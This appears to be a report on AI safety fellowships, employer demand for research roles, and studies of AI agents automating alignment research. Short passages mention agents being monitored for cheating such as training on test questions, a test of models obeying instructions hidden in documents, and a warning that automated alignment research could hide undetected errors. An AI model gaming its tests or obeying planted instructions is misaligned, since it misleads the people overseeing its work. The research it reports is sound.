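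This gives fellows on established agendas an advantage. Their mentors have often supervised many people, so an employer can compare a fellow with others the same mentor recommended. The mentor may also work for the employer. Someone on an obscure agenda could be just as good, but employers may not know the only person able to vouch for them. MATS alumni also credited résumés, connections and references combined more often than skill.

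A mentor's reference probably matters more to employers than the fellowship's name. Having attended a research fellowship is no longer unusual, and Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants.

A good reference doesn't always lead to a job. AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into their products, and they mostly fill the second kind of job with engineers who already work there, because they know the company's systems. Some large organizations also had enough supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

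### What three months can't show

Several interviewees wanted longer assessments, because a three-month project often can't show whether someone can do good research without close supervision. A fellow whose mentor chose the problem and corrected the plan every week may produce an excellent paper whether or not they can work independently.

Suppose that with a mentor's help, 80% of fellows who can work independently finish a good project, and so do 80% of those who can't. An employer then can't judge independence from a good project. If the mentor steps back and 60% of the independent fellows succeed, compared with 20% of the others, a good project becomes evidence of independence. A reference from MATS's extension, when fellows work more on their own, should therefore be more informative than one from the first twelve weeks.

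Other interviewees instead suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. These trials would produce less research and presumably leave less time for teaching.

MATS also relays a proposal for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation that rates qualities such as research taste, speed and independence separately. This could help employers compare fellows with different mentors. But MATS's earlier ratings mostly reflected one overall impression of each fellow, so a separate rating for independence might add little unless the mentor had seen the fellow work alone.

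### Iterators now, Connectors later

Employers currently want mostly Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, and fewer Connectors, who create new agendas. MATS's third category is Amplifiers, who know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

The categories come from an earlier edition of the report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. For that edition, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS conducted 31 interviews in the first half of 2024 and ranked what different employers and funders wanted.

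| Type of organization | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organizations had little use for a second Connector because most had formed around one founder's ideas. When MATS asked one interviewee whether another person with big ideas would help, the interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few existing directions to proposals on many new ones.

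In 2024, interviewees made no consistent prediction about future needs. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations MATS spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the daily experimental work. They also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. In a comment on the report, MATS added that AI companies still want Iterators, but increasingly want ones with excellent research taste or some of a Connector's abilities.

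It's unclear how much to trust these forecasts. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked, but that the categories still seemed sound to it. The two years won't be up until late 2027.

Even if the forecast is right, there may be few jobs for Connectors. Many interviewees in 2024 told yams and colleagues something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." If a manager who wanted 50 Iterators and 2 Connectors halved the first number and tripled the second, they would still hire about four Iterators for every Connector.

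One commenter objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector may do more good by founding an organization, and hiring plans wouldn't reflect the demand for founders.

Researchers who start as Iterators can move into other roles later. Yams and colleagues decided to favor Iterators when selecting fellows, partly because experienced Iterators often do well in roles meant for Connectors. Their examples of Iterators include Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, who both now direct other people's research.

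### Agents on problems with a score

Two studies from Anthropic support the expectation that AI will take over much of an Iterator's work, at least where a computer can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, from April. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

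share recovered = (strong model after teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing results and code, and recovered 97%. The agents' work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The best method also recovered 94% on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents hadn't worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

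The second study covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, the work went as follows:

1. AI agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model out of the behavior. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
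3. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a very low score on any one test greatly reduced the overall score. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 10% would get 40% overall, and if the 10% were 0%, it would get zero.

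The winning methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to work on each method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal on each of the seven.

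The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Suppose every idea had a 2% chance of working very well. The chance of at least one such success would be 95% with 150 ideas, but only 8% with four, which is about how many human ideas there were per problem. The agents could therefore have won by trying more ideas, even if their ideas were no better.

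A second result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to be hired for their research taste. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the results were about equally good, so experienced people's sense of where to begin had no detectable benefit on problems like these.

People chose the problems and the tests, and those choices mattered a great deal. Agents working with only one test tried to make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in documents, and they achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test. On two other tests of the same problem, the winning method achieved 2% of the possible improvement on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Someone still had to know that one test wasn't enough, much as sparse autoencoder researchers had to learn that a better copy of a model's activations wasn't necessarily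 more useful.

### Agents on open-ended questions

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

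One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude, a separate budget for experiments and full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the surrounding software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

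The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the problems began when those hypotheses failed.

The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on weak tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work, though it had 110 hours left to start again. The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for running Claude.

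AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it found a more realistic dataset.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and already had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may not hold for long.

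The study also had no human comparison. A beginner with six days might have failed too, perhaps in similar ways. Nanda has found that human fellows also need pressure to abandon failing projects. Agents' lack of judgment gives newcomers an opportunity only if the newcomers develop good judgment themselves.

### Opposite conclusions about joining

As AI does more of the research, newcomers may have less reason to join an established agenda. Quick experiments, standard tools and an agreed way to score results make an agenda good for beginners but also easy to automate. Someone could spend a year becoming a fast experimenter and then compete with software that does the same work more cheaply.

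AI agents and research fellows already cost comparable amounts per hour. In Anthropic's April study, an hour of agent time cost about $22, including the computing for experiments. A MATS fellow's stipend and compute budget in summer 2026 came to about $56 an hour, not counting housing, travel or the mentor's time.

The opposite conclusion is that mentors matter more. David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who reviewed one of the agents' papers, had argued months earlier that alignment research is short of people who can turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter (*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, 2026). This judgment becomes more valuable as experiments get easier to run. If newcomers learn it fastest from a mentor, they have more reason to join an agenda that has good ones.

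The risk of undetected mistakes strengthens this argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research on them could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company would then believe it had aligned a model when it hadn't. Using more agents would make this worse unless someone could tell which results to trust.

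Employers have begun to ask for judgment openly. A listing for a safety job at OpenAI said it was especially important for applicants to be "tasteful and strategic", according to Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem*. The salary was $295,000 to $445,000.

Anthropic is recruiting professors, technical founders and senior engineers for residencies of six weeks to six months, paid at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It says that the most important skills are increasingly framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already do this well. Residents don't need a background in machine learning.

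The residency is mixed news for newcomers. Even its experienced residents get a mentor and work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, which suggests that judgment from another field isn't enough by itself. But an employer that can recruit a professor with 20 years of practice has less need to train newcomers.

A twelve-week fellowship mostly teaches tactical taste, such as which experiment to run next, and agents already make many of those decisions. Strategic taste takes much longer to learn. Africa thought in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judgment about precise questions within 18 months, or by September 2027. Someone who starts a fellowship in January 2027 would have only about eight months before then.

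AI systems might also succeed without much taste. Anthropic suggests that agents could run so many cheap experiments that they find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found. People would then mainly need to make sure that the experiments measured the right thing, which is the part people did in the August study. That takes judgment, but it is a narrower skill than choosing an agenda, and a mentor can teach it through ordinary projects by asking what a good score would prove.

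On balance, learning to run experiments quickly is a weaker reason on its own to join an agenda than it used to be, but having a good mentor has held up better, provided the mentor gives fellows real decisions to make and explains their mistakes. A fellow who only carries out instructions mainly gets practice at running experiments, the part of the training that is losing value.

### Fewer junior tasks, fewer places to learn

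Even if judgment becomes the scarce skill, people have usually learned it by doing the work that AI agents are taking over. Nanda and Ngo both think judgment builds on hands-on practice.

Employers already see a version of this problem in software. They told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers do, because they notice and fix badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept what the tool produces, and the team has to rewrite it later. The senior engineers presumably learned to recognize bad code by writing bad code themselves.

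If agents can do a junior researcher's work, no single organization has much reason to hire one, because doing so takes a senior researcher's time now and the benefit may go to whichever organization employs that person later. Suppose the field hires 100 juniors a year and one in five is ready to supervise others after five years. If hiring falls to 40, the number of new supervisors will fall from 20 a year to 8, but the drop won't show for five years. The field is already short of supervisors.

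Agents could also help newcomers learn. In the August study, agents produced about 150 scored methods for a problem in two days or less. A newcomer who predicted each score before seeing it could check about as many predictions as someone who asks a mentor about three decisions a week for a year. The newcomer would learn which methods raise a score, but would still need someone to tell them whether the score matters.

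Some junior work is already changing in this direction. Both Anthropic studies came from the company's fellowship program, and Chen, the first author of the second, was a fellow. In that study, the agents proposed and tried the training methods, while Chen and colleagues chose and checked the tests, set up AI monitors to look for cheating, and interpreted the results.

Fellowships may survive a fall in junior hiring, because their funders want to develop people and don't need the fellows' labor. But fellows need jobs afterwards. Kairos and Constellation think that safety research may be automated sooner than most other work, and that additional researchers outside the top 10% already bring smaller returns. They were promoting a program for organizers and managers, so they had reason to stress this. If they are right, a fellowship could become one of the few places left to learn research judgment,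 while also becoming less likely to lead to a job.
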